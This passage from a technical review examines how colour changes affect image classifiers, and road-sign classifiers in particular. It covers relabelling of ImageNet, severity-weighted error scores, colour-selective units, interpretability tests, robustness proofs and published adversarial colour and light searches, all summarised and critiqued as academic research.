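where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The measure needs a complete list of labels for each picture, which the original ImageNet lacks. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and found that 33.3 per cent show objects from more than one class. About 12 per cent of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8 per cent of pictures that contain nothing from the list. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which reviews earlier relabelling work, gives an estimate of about 20 per cent for label errors.

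Earlier projects found several valid labels in 11 to 22 per cent of pictures, but such figures depend on which objects annotators count as present. Volkov's team first tried to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so the team labelled only objects that a viewer notices immediately. A distant traffic light a few pixels wide might therefore be a valid label under the first rule and an error under the second.

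The number of errors can differ severalfold depending on which labels count as correct. On the 16,666 pictures with several labels, EVA-02 was right 58.8 per cent of the time if only the largest object counted, 84.7 per cent if the two largest did, and 91.1 per cent if any valid label did. The same answers therefore gave about 6,870 errors under the first rule and 1,480 under the last.

Over the whole validation set, however, replacing the original labels with the new ones raised EVA-02's accuracy only from 91.33 to 91.38 per cent. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model not trained specifically on ImageNet's labels, gained 5.1 points. Networks trained on those labels seem to learn the patterns in them, including the mistakes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) shows a suspension bridge that EVA-02 and two other trained classifiers labelled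 a pier. Volkov and colleagues found another suspension bridge that ImageNet labels "pier".

On the 625 classes that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, EVA-02's accuracy was also almost the same under the old and new labels, but some of the pictures counted as correct were different. It was right under both sets of labels for 84.4 per cent of pictures, under only the old labels for 5.8 per cent, and under only the new ones for 5.7 per cent. The last figure is somewhat inflated because Kisel and colleagues accepted any answer for pictures with no valid label.

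Pictures with several valid labels can also distort comparisons between sets of pictures. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 classifiers on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a later set collected in the same way. Accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 when only one label counted as correct, but 0 to 11 points lower when any valid label counted. They attribute much of the single-label gap to ImageNetV2's larger share of pictures with several labels, which was 48 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for ImageNet. Some of the difference between those shares may come from the labelling, because different projects supplied the labels for the two sets and Volkov's later figure for ImageNet is twice as high.

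In colour tests, testers should report changes from a valid label to an invalid one separately from changes between valid labels. Changes between valid labels still matter if a car needs to detect the sign, because a new label such as "traffic light" may correctly identify another object in the photograph but no longer identifies the sign.

### The cost of confusing one sign with another

Reading a 20 limit as 70 could make an automated car speed, while taking a school crossing for a cycle crossing would still prompt it to take care. Gao and colleagues turned this difference into a score. They gave each possible confusion between GTSRB's 43 sign types a severity level: 0 for no safety risk, 1 for minor effects and 2 for a possible serious accident. The levels count as 0, 1 and 10 points. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of all test pictures that show sign *i* and receive label *j*, and $S_{ij}$ is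 the points for that confusion, then

$$R = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}S_{ij} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{safety score} = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

The researchers used the score to combine three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, an approach called N-version machine learning. They measured each network's risk *R* on half of the 12,630 GTSRB test pictures and tested the combination on the other half. In weighted soft voting, the system multiplies each network's label probabilities by a weight, adds the results for each label and chooses the label with the highest total. The weights, which are inversely proportional to risk, were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

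| System | Accuracy | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft voting, weights chosen by GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 |
| Soft voting, weights based on risk | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

Voting with the weights that GPT-4o chose was the most accurate method, slightly ahead of voting with the risk-based weights, but it made more errors at both levels of severity. When the team split the test pictures again, risk-based voting made 14 severe errors and 28 minor ones, compared with 16 and 25 for EfficientNetB0 alone. All these counts are small, so the evidence that voting prevents dangerous confusions on ordinary pictures is weak.

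The advantage was larger under an attack that searches for pixel patterns that cause errors. Under the milder setting of this attack, EfficientNetB0 made 118 severe errors and the risk-weighted vote made 48, although the vote's accuracy was only 62.2 per cent. These patterns differ from a tint, however. Voting helps when the networks fail on different pictures, so it could do little for a sign too overexposed for any of them to classify correctly.

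The severity levels are also a matter of judgement. Gao and colleagues assign level 0 to a stop sign read as "go right", although a car that acted on that label might not stop. Their score also leaves out missed signs, which they list as a separate type of failure. A pretrained classifier's change from "street sign" to "pole" is closer to a missed sign than to a confusion between signs, so a test on road scenes would need to give it its own severity level. The tester could then multiply each cell of the transition table by its severity and compare colour changes by the harm they might cause as well as by how many labels they change.

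## How networks use colour inside

Researchers can measure a tint's effect on a classifier's output by counting label changes, but to learn how the tint causes those changes, they examine the filters and units between the pixels and the scores.

### Colour filters and edge filters

The first layer of a convolutional network such as AlexNet or ResNet-50 is a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights with one weight per colour channel at every position. The network slides each filter across the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight over it and adds up the products. The sum is the filter's response at that place.

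Two invented filters show how differently these responses can depend on colour. The colour filter adds 0.5 times red, −0.25 times green and −0.25 times blue, so any grey gives zero. The edge filter averages the three channels and takes the difference between neighbouring pixels. The table shows how both filters respond to the stop sign's red and white, first under the mild warm tint and then with every pixel replaced by the average of its channels.

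| | Colour filter on the red | Colour filter on the white | Edge filter where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 0 | 127 |
| Warm tint | 91 | 16.5 | 121 |
| Grey version | 0 | 0 | 127 |

The tint changes the edge response by about 4 per cent. It raises the colour filter's response to the red by 14 per cent and makes the filter respond to the lettering, where its response was previously zero. Removing the colour reduces the colour filter's response to zero but leaves the edge response intact, because the sign's red is much darker than its white.

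### Units selective for hue

Later layers combine these responses, so a unit deep in the network can depend on colour and shape together. Hu and Shi report that in 2017 Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk identified units in AlexNet and VGG-19 that process hue.

One way to find such units is the colour selectivity index, which *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) applies to CLIP. The researchers take the 100 ImageNet patches that activate a unit most strongly, convert them to greyscale and measure how much the activation drops. The larger the drop, the more the unit's response depends on colour rather than shape alone. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found that in VGG-M, an early convolutional network, 30 per cent of units in the second layer and around 20 per cent in deeper layers were colour-selective.

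CLIP has a slightly lower share of colour-selective units than ordinary object classifiers. The hues that colour-selective units respond to most strongly closely follow the distribution of hues in ImageNet (correlation 0.965), so few units respond most strongly to rare colours.

*How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) studies opponent units, which are excited by one hue and inhibited by another. Networks with a narrow early layer learned a simple code based on extreme red, green and blue values, while wide, shallow networks responded to hue in a much less regular way. Trained networks favoured green and magenta.

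In Hu and Shi's test of coloured overlays, pure green and pure magenta were also the two most damaging of the 27 colours for five of the six networks, all but GoogLeNet. Hu and Shi suggest that green does so much harm because the training set contains many green pictures, but this does not explain magenta. Units that compare green with magenta fit the pattern better, because they would react strongly to both overlays. The match is only suggestive, because the two studies used different networks and neither removed the units to see whether the errors stopped.

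### Colour in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the picture as a list of numbers, which successive layers update, so it is less clear what counts as a unit. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how transformers respond to the orientation of lines, compares several definitions, including single numbers in a patch's list and the neurons inside each layer. A count of colour-selective units in a transformer also depends on which definition is used.

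In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined neurons in four 12-layer transformers. Their method finds which of 113,305 pictures activate a neuron most, then uses CLIP to choose the word that best fits those pictures from a list of 20,000. They kept only the most reliable labels, which covered roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer. Colours were the largest category of label in the first layer, where one network had 19 neurons labelled "green", but they had almost disappeared by the last layer.

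The last layers may still use colour. Each neuron gets only a one-word label, so a neuron that responds only when it detects both red and an octagon would probably be labelled with the name of an object. The greyscale test would still identify it as colour-selective, which may explain why that test finds many colour-selective neurons deep in VGG-M.

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, showed eleven transformers 330 standard colour samples and checked whether colours that people name alike also had similar features. In CLIP-type models and DINOv2, the match weakened towards the output. It lasted to the output only in masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, perhaps because that task requires exact colours. Their final features had a correlation of about 0.67 with human colour naming, compared with 0.58 for the best of the others. A weaker match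 does not show that a tint affects the label less.

Igali and Shamoi also trained simple readouts, called probes, to recover colours from the features of ordinary photographs. For CLIP-type models, the probes were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate on the colour of the main object than on that of the background. The gap for masked autoencoders was at most 2 points. A small sign in a street scene may count as background, so a CLIP-type model could retain the colour of a nearby car better than that of the sign.

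The size of a colour change in a network's features also seems to differ from the size people perceive. Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, tested about 50 pretrained networks on plain patches of colour. Around each reference colour, they sampled 250 colours that people would barely distinguish from it and 250 that people would distinguish. From these 500, they picked the 250 closest to the reference in the network's features. They compared this set with the 250 barely distinguishable colours by dividing the number of colours in both sets by the number in either.

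The best network scored about 0.22 out of 1, which the paper describes as weak agreement. However, picking 250 of the 500 colours at random would score about 0.33. Unless the published description leaves out a step, every network did worse than chance, which would be surprising for colours arranged around a central reference. The scores are therefore hard to interpret until someone repeats the test.

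Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, reports that a retrained transformer judged the angle of blue lines (median error 7.2 degrees) less accurately than that of orange lines (5.3 degrees). This is weak evidence of colour-selective units, because the study measured errors rather than the responses of units. The blue lines may simply have had less contrast with the background.

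### The 2018 filter experiment

*Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets*, which Prabhushankar, Kwon and two colleagues presented in 2018, directly tests what happens when a sign classifier loses its colour filters. The team first took 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Each patch has 192 values, and the team removed the correlations between them with a step called whitening.

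The team then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. With *P* for the patches and $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes each response into the range from 0 to 1, the filter responses *s* and the reconstruction $\tilde P$ are

$$s = \sigma(W_1^{\mathsf T}P + b_1), \qquad \tilde P = W_2^{\mathsf T}s + b_2$$

The columns of $W_1$ are the filters. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an elastic-net penalty on the weights:

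$$J = \lVert \tilde P - P\rVert_2^2 + \beta\lVert W\rVert_1 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_2^2$$

The $\beta$ term, set to 5, penalises the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. On its own, it tends to keep one of several similar filters and drop the rest. The $\lambda$ term, set to 0.003, penalises squared weights and allows similar filters to remain. The filters had no obvious meaning with either penalty alone, but using both separated them into recognisable patches of colour and edges at various angles. Using both also made the reconstructions less faithful.

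To sort the filters automatically, the team calculated the kurtosis of each filter's weights *w*, where $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma_w$ their standard deviation:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(w-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma_w^4}$$

Kurtosis is high when a few weights are large and the rest are near zero. A filter for a short edge, with six weights of +1 and six of −1 in each channel and zeros elsewhere, has a kurtosis of 5.3. A uniform red filter, with weights of +1 in the red channel and −0.5 in the other two, has a kurtosis of 1.5. The team chose limits by trial, classing filters above 5 as edge filters and those below 2 as colour filters.

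The measure captures how concentrated a filter's weights are, which is only indirectly related to colour. An edge filter that is positive throughout its left half and negative throughout its right half has a kurtosis of 1 and would count as a colour filter. A filter for a short edge between red and green could count as an edge filter, even though it responds to colour. The method worked because the elastic-net filters happened to fall into two clear groups.

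Finally, the team gave the colour filters a weight of zero and the edge filters a weight of one, then trained a softmax classifier on the remaining responses to CURE-TSR's unaltered training crops. The classifier's accuracy stayed high and steady across the five decolorisation levels, while every method that used colour input without removing the colour filters became less accurate.

When the same elastic-net autoencoder used all its filters, its accuracy fell as colour faded, so the discarded filters were responsible for the decline in this system. However, the team trained a new classifier after removing them, so the result shows that edges are enough to recognise these 14 sign types, but not how removing the colour filters from an already trained network would affect it. The test also used faded colour rather than a tint. A tint leaves the colour filters active but changes their responses.

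### What a classifier loses without colour

Two greyscale methods in the same experiment were also unaffected by decolorisation, but they were less accurate than all the others on the first four levels. Part of this gap is due to their use of raw grey pixels, since the edge-filter method was more accurate even though it also did not use the colour filters. But colour versions of the same simple pixel classifiers also did better than the greyscale ones until the fifth level, so even faded colour was useful to them.

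How much colour helps depends on which signs the classifier must tell apart. For two sign types *A* and *B*, with shape *s* and colour *c* treated as independent clues, the odds are

$$\frac{P(A\mid s,c)}{P(B\mid s,c)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\cdot\frac{P(s\mid A)}{P(s\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(c\mid A)}{P(c\mid B)}$$

Networks do not calculate these ratios explicitly, but the formula describes what an ideal classifier would do. The colour ratio for speed limits of 20 and 70 is 1 because both signs have the same colours, so colour cannot help tell them apart. The ratio is far from 1 for a red no-entry sign and a blue "ahead only" sign, so colour helps distinguish them even though both are round.

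Suppose "no entry" and "ahead only" signs are equally common. The white bar favours "no entry" by 20 to 1 and the red favours it by 50 to 1, so the combined odds are 1,000 to 1. At dusk, a bluish cast makes the red register as blue. A classifier that still uses daylight ratios treats this as 50 to 1 in favour of "ahead only". The odds for "no entry" fall to 20 to 50, and the label changes to "ahead only". If red signs look blue in that light almost as often as blue signs do, the colour ratio should be close to 1, and the bar alone would still give the right answer.

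Colour misleads a classifier that relies on it as much in poor light as in good light. For example, dark and bluish stop signs caused errors in Eykholt and colleagues' colour extractor.

### Attention maps and worn signs

Heat maps are a popular way to explain a wrong label, because they highlight the parts of the picture that contributed to it. One widely used method, Grad-CAM, starts from a late layer, where each unit has a coarse grid of responses $A_k$ covering the picture. It calculates how much a label's score would rise if those responses rose slightly, averages this over the grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and combines the grids:

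$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

High values mark places whose features raise that label's score. Hu and Shi applied an earlier version of the method to pictures with coloured overlays. In their examples, the highlighted area disappeared from a French loaf and moved from a white stork to other objects. This might suggest that colour changes cause errors by making the network rely less on the object.

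*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of damaged road signs, found a case where the highlighted area barely moved. The researchers trained an image generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. Their method, AdvWT, adds fading, cracks, rust, peeling paint or dirt to a clean sign, then searches for a version that the classifier mislabels. It strengthens the change in up to 15 steps and tries 30 variations at each step.

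A ResNet-18 sign classifier mislabelled 3.5 per cent of the undamaged test pictures and 96.2 per cent of those with damage chosen by the search. An ordinary classifier was right on 90.1 per cent of photographs of signs with real damage, so the search finds damage that causes far more errors than normal wear does. In a survey, 32 people rated the altered signs 3.66 out of 5 for realism and real photographs 4.17. The survey had no question about whether they could still read the signs.

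In a single illustration from Irshad and colleagues, Grad-CAM highlighted the digit 8 on an undamaged sign. After AdvWT altered the sign, Grad-CAM still highlighted the meaningful part, but the classifier mislabelled the sign. The researchers do not measure how often this happens.

The map shows where the evidence came from but not what it was. A digit that has lost part of its outline and one that has only faded can both produce a map centred on the digit. The wear also changes shape, texture and colour together, so the example cannot show which of them caused the error. A map that moves is no easier to interpret, because the change in features that altered the label may also have moved the map.

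Changing the colour of only part of the picture is a more direct test. A tester can tint only the sign in one copy and everything except the sign in another. If only the second copy changes the classifier's label, the background is responsible. This test works with any classifier, even one whose internal features are inaccessible.

### Removing a feature and checking the label

A unit that responds to stop signs could depend on their red colour or their octagonal shape, and its activation, like a heat map, does not show which. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes this ambiguity for colours and textures that occur together, and proposes changing a feature to see what it represents.

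They use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such features as hypotheses to test by intervention. If *h* is the list of numbers for one patch, $z_k$ the strength of feature *k* and $w_k$ its direction, Gu and colleagues replace *h* with

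$$h' = h + (\gamma-1)\,z_k w_k$$

A $\gamma$ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. A decoder then turns the altered features back into a picture, which shows what the feature represents.

The team tested whether these pictures help by asking GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, to predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For DINOv3 features on car photographs, the model was right 67.4 per cent of the time after seeing examples that strongly activate the feature, and 68.4 per cent when it also saw the altered pictures. Examples that barely activate the feature helped more, raising accuracy to 73.2 per cent. On ImageNet, adding the altered pictures to the strong examples lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent. The benefit is small and inconsistent, and the test did not measure how a feature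 affects the label.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to test whether a feature affects a network's output. The researchers set one feature to zero in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, then run the remaining layers and measure how the margin and label change. They repeat this with a randomly chosen feature for comparison. They also encode and decode the activations without removing anything, to measure the distortion the autoencoder itself introduces. The same design could test whether a colour feature causes a label change. This invented example gives the score for "street sign" minus the score for "traffic light".

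| | Original photograph | Tinted photograph | Effect of the tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network unchanged | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Encoded and decoded only | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Random feature removed | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Warm-hue feature removed | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Only removing the warm-hue feature prevents the label change, and it reduces the tint's effect from 0.9 to 0.2. That would be strong evidence that most of the effect passes through this feature. The feature could still matter even if removing it made no difference, because other features may carry the same information.

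Being able to read a colour from a network's features is weaker evidence. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, rotated the hue of objects through the full colour wheel and followed the features of pretrained networks. Between 84 and 88 per cent of the variation fitted a simple wave pattern in the hue angle $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) \approx a_0 + a_1\cos\theta + b_1\sin\theta + a_2\cos 2\theta + b_2\sin 2\theta$$

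An untrained network fitted the pattern better than a trained one, at 97.6 compared with 86.8 per cent. Much of the pattern therefore comes from the pictures and the network's design, so finding it does not show that the network has learned to use colour. Sun also found that a random operation on the features could score higher than a properly fitted one on a geometric measure of hue rotation, yet completely disrupt the network's later output. Any claim that a feature controls the response to a tint therefore needs to be checked against the labels.

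## Theory, proofs and searches for the worst natural colour change

Testing a sample of tints leaves the tints in between unchecked. A proof can show that no tint in a range changes the classifier's label, and a search can find one that does. Both usually consider the worst case, which may be rare on a real road.

### A theorem about small perturbations

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove that small changes can alter the labels of most pictures, whatever the classifier. They consider every possible picture of *n* by *n* pixels with *h* colour channels, with channel values scaled from 0 to 1. A class is the set of all pictures that receive the same label. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one picture but no more than half of all possible pictures. At most one class can contain more than half.

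For any positive number *c*, let *k* be a number of channel values that someone may change freely:

$$k = 2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n$$

In every interesting class, the share of pictures that keep their label under all such changes is less than $2e^{-2c^2}$. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, setting *c* to 1.63 makes this limit about 1 per cent and *k* about 630. So for at least 99 per cent of the pictures in the class, the label can be changed by altering about 630 of the 150,528 channel values, or 0.4 per cent.

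The proof treats each picture as a point and joins two points if the pictures differ in a single channel value. A picture is safe if no path of *k* steps leads from it to another class, so every picture within *k* steps of a safe one is in the same class. With so many dimensions, adding every picture within *k* steps makes a set far larger. If a large share of a class were safe, the enlarged safe set would be bigger than the class that contains it, which is impossible.

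### Why the theorem does not settle the colour case

The theorem allows every channel value to change separately, whereas a global tint has only three settings, one gain per channel, and a brightness change has one. The nearest picture with a different label may therefore be impossible to produce with a tint.

Suppose the gap between two scores is a weighted sum of all 150,528 values, with weights of equal size and random signs. An attacker can change each value by 2 levels in whichever direction reduces the gap, so the effects add up. If the whole picture becomes 2 levels brighter instead, most of the effects cancel, and the gap typically changes by about 1/388 as much.

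Conversely, a classifier can be nearly as robust as possible to arbitrary pixel changes and still be extremely sensitive to brightness. Dai and Gifford show that their limit is close to the best possible by using a classifier that adds up all the channel values and outputs 1 if the total is at least half the maximum, and 0 otherwise. In one of its classes, at least half of the pictures keep their label whichever 46 channel values someone changes. However, raising every value by one level out of 255 would switch practically every picture labelled 0 to 1.

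The theorem also weights all possible pictures equally, and almost all of them look like random static. Photographs are such a tiny fraction that every one of them could be in the 1 per cent the theorem doesn't cover.

Dai and Gifford point out that their result also applies to human vision. They imagine a person who labels pictures on a monitor but leaves at least half of all possible pictures, such as static, unlabelled. The labelled pictures then form an interesting class, and small changes can turn most of them into unlabelled ones. A line drawing has the reverse effect, since it changes few pixels but adds an object people recognise at once. Because the theorem covers people and networks equally, it cannot explain why a tint changes a network's label but not a person's.

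### Pixel distance and visible colour

Researchers often measure a change by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all channel values. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture rises by 2 levels out of 255, the norm is

$$\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{224\times224\times3}\approx 3.04$$

The table compares this with other changes to a picture of the same size.

| Change | Euclidean norm |
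|---|---|
| Three pixels turn from black to white | 3.00 |
| Every value rises by 2 levels | 3.04 |
| Distance sufficient for 99% of an interesting class | 6.29 |
| Mild warm tint on a plain mid-grey picture | 15.9 |

The third figure comes from a version of the theorem that accounts for the number of levels per channel. A viewer would see three white dots on a dark sign but would hardly notice a uniform shift of 2 levels, although the two changes have almost equal norms. A norm limit of 6.29 would allow 13 such dots but exclude the mild warm tint, which an ordinary camera could produce. Pixel distance is therefore a poor guide to visible colour change, and robustness within a small norm limit guarantees little about tints.

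### Proving that a range of colours is safe

Verification calculates limits on a network's scores for every setting in a range, including those that nobody tests. Let $g_t(x)$ be photograph *x* with colour setting *t*, *T* the permitted range, *y* the original label and $z_j$ the score of label *j*. The label is safe throughout the range if

$$\min_{t\in T}\Big[z_y\big(g_t(x)\big)-\max_{j\neq y}z_j\big(g_t(x)\big)\Big]>0$$

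If brightness may vary by 10 per cent either way, a channel value of 0.8 can lie anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. A simple verifier computes such an interval for every input value, then the lowest and highest response of each unit, layer by layer, up to the class scores.

Consider an invented network with one input *r* and two units, $A=\max(0, r-0.6)$ and $B=\max(0, r-0.7)$. The margin is $2A-2B$.

| Range of *r* | Range of *A* | Range of *B* | Lowest margin the verifier can guarantee |
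|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.18 | −0.12 |
| 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.04 |

The true margin is 0.2 at every brightness in the range, so the label never changes. The verifier cannot prove this in one pass because it combines the lowest *A* with the highest *B*, which never occur at the same brightness. Splitting the range in two makes the intervals narrow enough for a proof. For three channel gains, halving each range gives eight cases to check. Halving the range of each of the 150,528 channel values would give $2^{150{,}528}$ cases, so this approach suits global colour changes much better than arbitrary pixel noise.

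A hue shift is more complicated than a brightness change because it affects the three colour channels differently depending on the original colour. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020) handles this by placing the colour conversion in front of the network as extra layers, so that the verifier can treat the hue shift itself as the input. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) verifies classifiers, including some for German road signs, against haze, contrast changes and blur. Its haze blends every pixel with a fixed colour, so a single number sets its strength.

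Such a proof covers one photograph and one formula for the colour change. A real camera clips bright values and processes colours in ways that the formula may omit. The guaranteed limits are usually looser for deeper networks, so a verifier may be unable to reach a decision on many photographs.

Proofs and searches together can narrow down worst-case accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs correctly, a verifier proves 50 of them safe, and a search finds a harmful tint for 30 others. The remaining 20 are undecided, so worst-case accuracy on the 100 photographs is between 50 and 70 per cent.

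### Searches over hue, saturation and colour

The simplest search tries random settings until one changes the classifier's label. Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the hue and saturation of each CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount at every pixel, with up to 1,000 attempts per picture. The largest permitted saturation shift started at zero and grew with each attempt, so the search favoured small shifts in saturation but not in hue. They described the results as natural-looking but did not ask viewers to judge them.

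Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, tried to avoid implausible colours by first dividing each picture into regions. Their method leaves people unchanged, keeps vegetation, water and sky within natural colour ranges, and can give everything else any colour. It could therefore turn a red road sign blue, although it never changes lightness. The altered pictures scored almost the same as the originals on an automatic measure designed to predict people's ratings, but the study did not include human ratings.

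*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduced cAdv, a method that uses a network trained to colour greyscale photographs. The user can guide this network with hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen places. cAdv adjusts the hints until the classifier returns a chosen wrong label, using the classifier's internal calculations to decide which adjustments help. It starts from 50 hints taken from the original picture, mostly in areas such as roads, where few colours look plausible.

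Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 people pairs of original and altered pictures for three seconds each and asked which looked realistic. Participants chose the altered picture in 43 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on how tightly the method restricted the colours. If the two were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50 per cent. Participants did not have to name the object, so the experiment tested whether the pictures looked realistic but not whether their content remained recognisable.

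When the team changed the colouring network itself, without using hints, the pictures were less realistic but gave some insight into the errors. Turning a grey road blue made a classifier label a car "tench", a fish the classifier may associate with blue water. cAdv also changed "stop sign" to "cat sitting" in an image-captioning program's output.

### Searches for harmful light on road signs

Searches on road signs have mostly used patches of light rather than tints. In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues simulated a circle of light on a sign and searched for the position and size that harmed the classifier most. Their method moves the circle slightly, checks how the classifier's confidence changes and continues in the more harmful direction. It needs the confidence scores but not access to the network's internals.

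The researchers first trained a network to imitate lighting, using four pictures of each sign type with brightness and colours adjusted by hand. Their test pictures came from GTSRB and the American LISA dataset. They divided these into day and night by average lightness, excluding the darkest pictures and those of intermediate lightness. After 120 trial pictures per photograph, the search succeeded for 61 to 82 per cent of daytime signs and 87 to 99 per cent of night-time signs, depending on the dataset and classifier.

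The team also tested four real signs on a university campus, using sunlight reflected from a round mirror by day and a flashlight by night. The classifier misread all four under both kinds of light. But for each sign, the researchers had retrained the light simulator on a 20-second video of that sign and then searched for a harmful position. They describe the light as inconspicuous but did not ask drivers or other viewers about it.

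In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested shadows, light patches and simulated obstructions on GTSRB and a second sign dataset. Networks with spatial transformers were the most robust, especially when the lighting changed. These components learn to shift, scale or rotate the picture before the rest of the network classifies it.

| Search | Network and pictures | Result | Human rating of naturalness |
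|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7% | None |
| ColorFool (Shamsabadi and colleagues) | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and AlexNet on ImageNet | Succeeded for 91.7%, 93.4% and 99.5% of pictures | None; automatic score only |
| cAdv (Bhattad and colleagues) | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 on ImageNet | Produced the chosen wrong label for 99.7% to 100% of pictures | Altered picture preferred in 43% to 48% of pairs |
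| Hsiao and colleagues | Four sign classifiers, two each for GTSRB and LISA | Succeeded for 61% to 99% of pictures | None |

Many of the colours that fool one network do not fool another. ColorFool pictures made to fool one of the three ImageNet networks fooled the other two in 11 to 59 per cent of cases, and the range for cAdv was 18 to 31 per cent. The searches therefore often find weaknesses of a particular network rather than colours that are difficult for classifiers in general.

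### Why search success is not a failure rate on the road

A search succeeds if it finds one harmful setting, however rare that setting is in practice. If *F* is the classifier and *D(x)* describes how often each colour setting occurs for scene *x*, the success rate of a perfect search, *S*, and the rate of label changes on the road, *R*, are

$$S=\mathbb{P}_x\big(\exists\,t\in T:\ F(g_t(x))\neq F(x)\big)$$

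$$R=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim D(x)}\Big[\mathbb{I}\big(F(g_t(x))\neq F(x)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose that for each of 100 photographs, a narrow band of tints covering 1 per cent of the range changes the classifier's label. A thorough search finds such a tint for all 100 photographs, but a tint chosen uniformly at random from the range changes the label only 1 per cent of the time. If the band corresponds to an unusual kind of light, the label changes even less often on the road.

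Hosseini and Poovendran's results show how much the number of attempts matters. A single random hue shift changed the label for just over 14 per cent of pictures, whereas up to 1,000 attempts left only 5.7 per cent correctly labelled. Even the 14 per cent figure comes from hues drawn from the whole colour wheel. In Hsiao and colleagues' daytime tests on GTSRB, the attack's success rate against one classifier rose from 50.4 to 75.2 per cent as the number of trial pictures increased from 40 to 400. The range of possible light patches was the same, so the increase came from searching longer. The search described earlier for sign wear that causes errors also produced far more errors than photographs of real damage did.

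The error rate on the road can also be higher than a search over tints suggests, because real scenes include glare, blur and sensor noise, which the search leaves out. A search would be more useful if it continued after its first success and measured what share of the range changes the label and the smallest change that does so. Researchers would still need to measure how often such colour changes occur on real roads.

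### The objection to the adversarial stop sign

Papers on adversarial attacks often justify the research with the example of a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question this example in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, so they don't need a change too subtle for people to notice. A safe car must cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also fall over or are hidden by branches.

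Attack researchers could reply that a subtle change is harder to discover. Other drivers can see that a stop sign is missing, and the authorities can replace it, but a spot of reflected sunlight leaves no trace. A misread sign may also be worse than a missing one, since the car may follow a false speed limit. These replies have some merit, but the attacker would still have to aim light precisely at a sign and predict how a particular classifier will respond, and someone able to do that could probably also dazzle the camera.

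Natural colour changes avoid the objection because they need no attacker. Hsiao and colleagues mention sunlight reflected from buildings and a car's own headlights as possible causes. Without an attacker, however, the problem is one of ordinary reliability, where how often errors occur matters more than the worst case. A high success rate under search therefore does not by itself show that natural colour changes are a serious problem. The pictures a search finds are still useful as difficult test cases and training material.

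### Adversarial training and reliance on colour

Adversarial training mostly uses pictures altered with pixel noise, and the evidence that this makes classifiers less sensitive to colour changes is weak. The ImageNet-P results suggested that such training may do little to reduce sensitivity to brightness changes.

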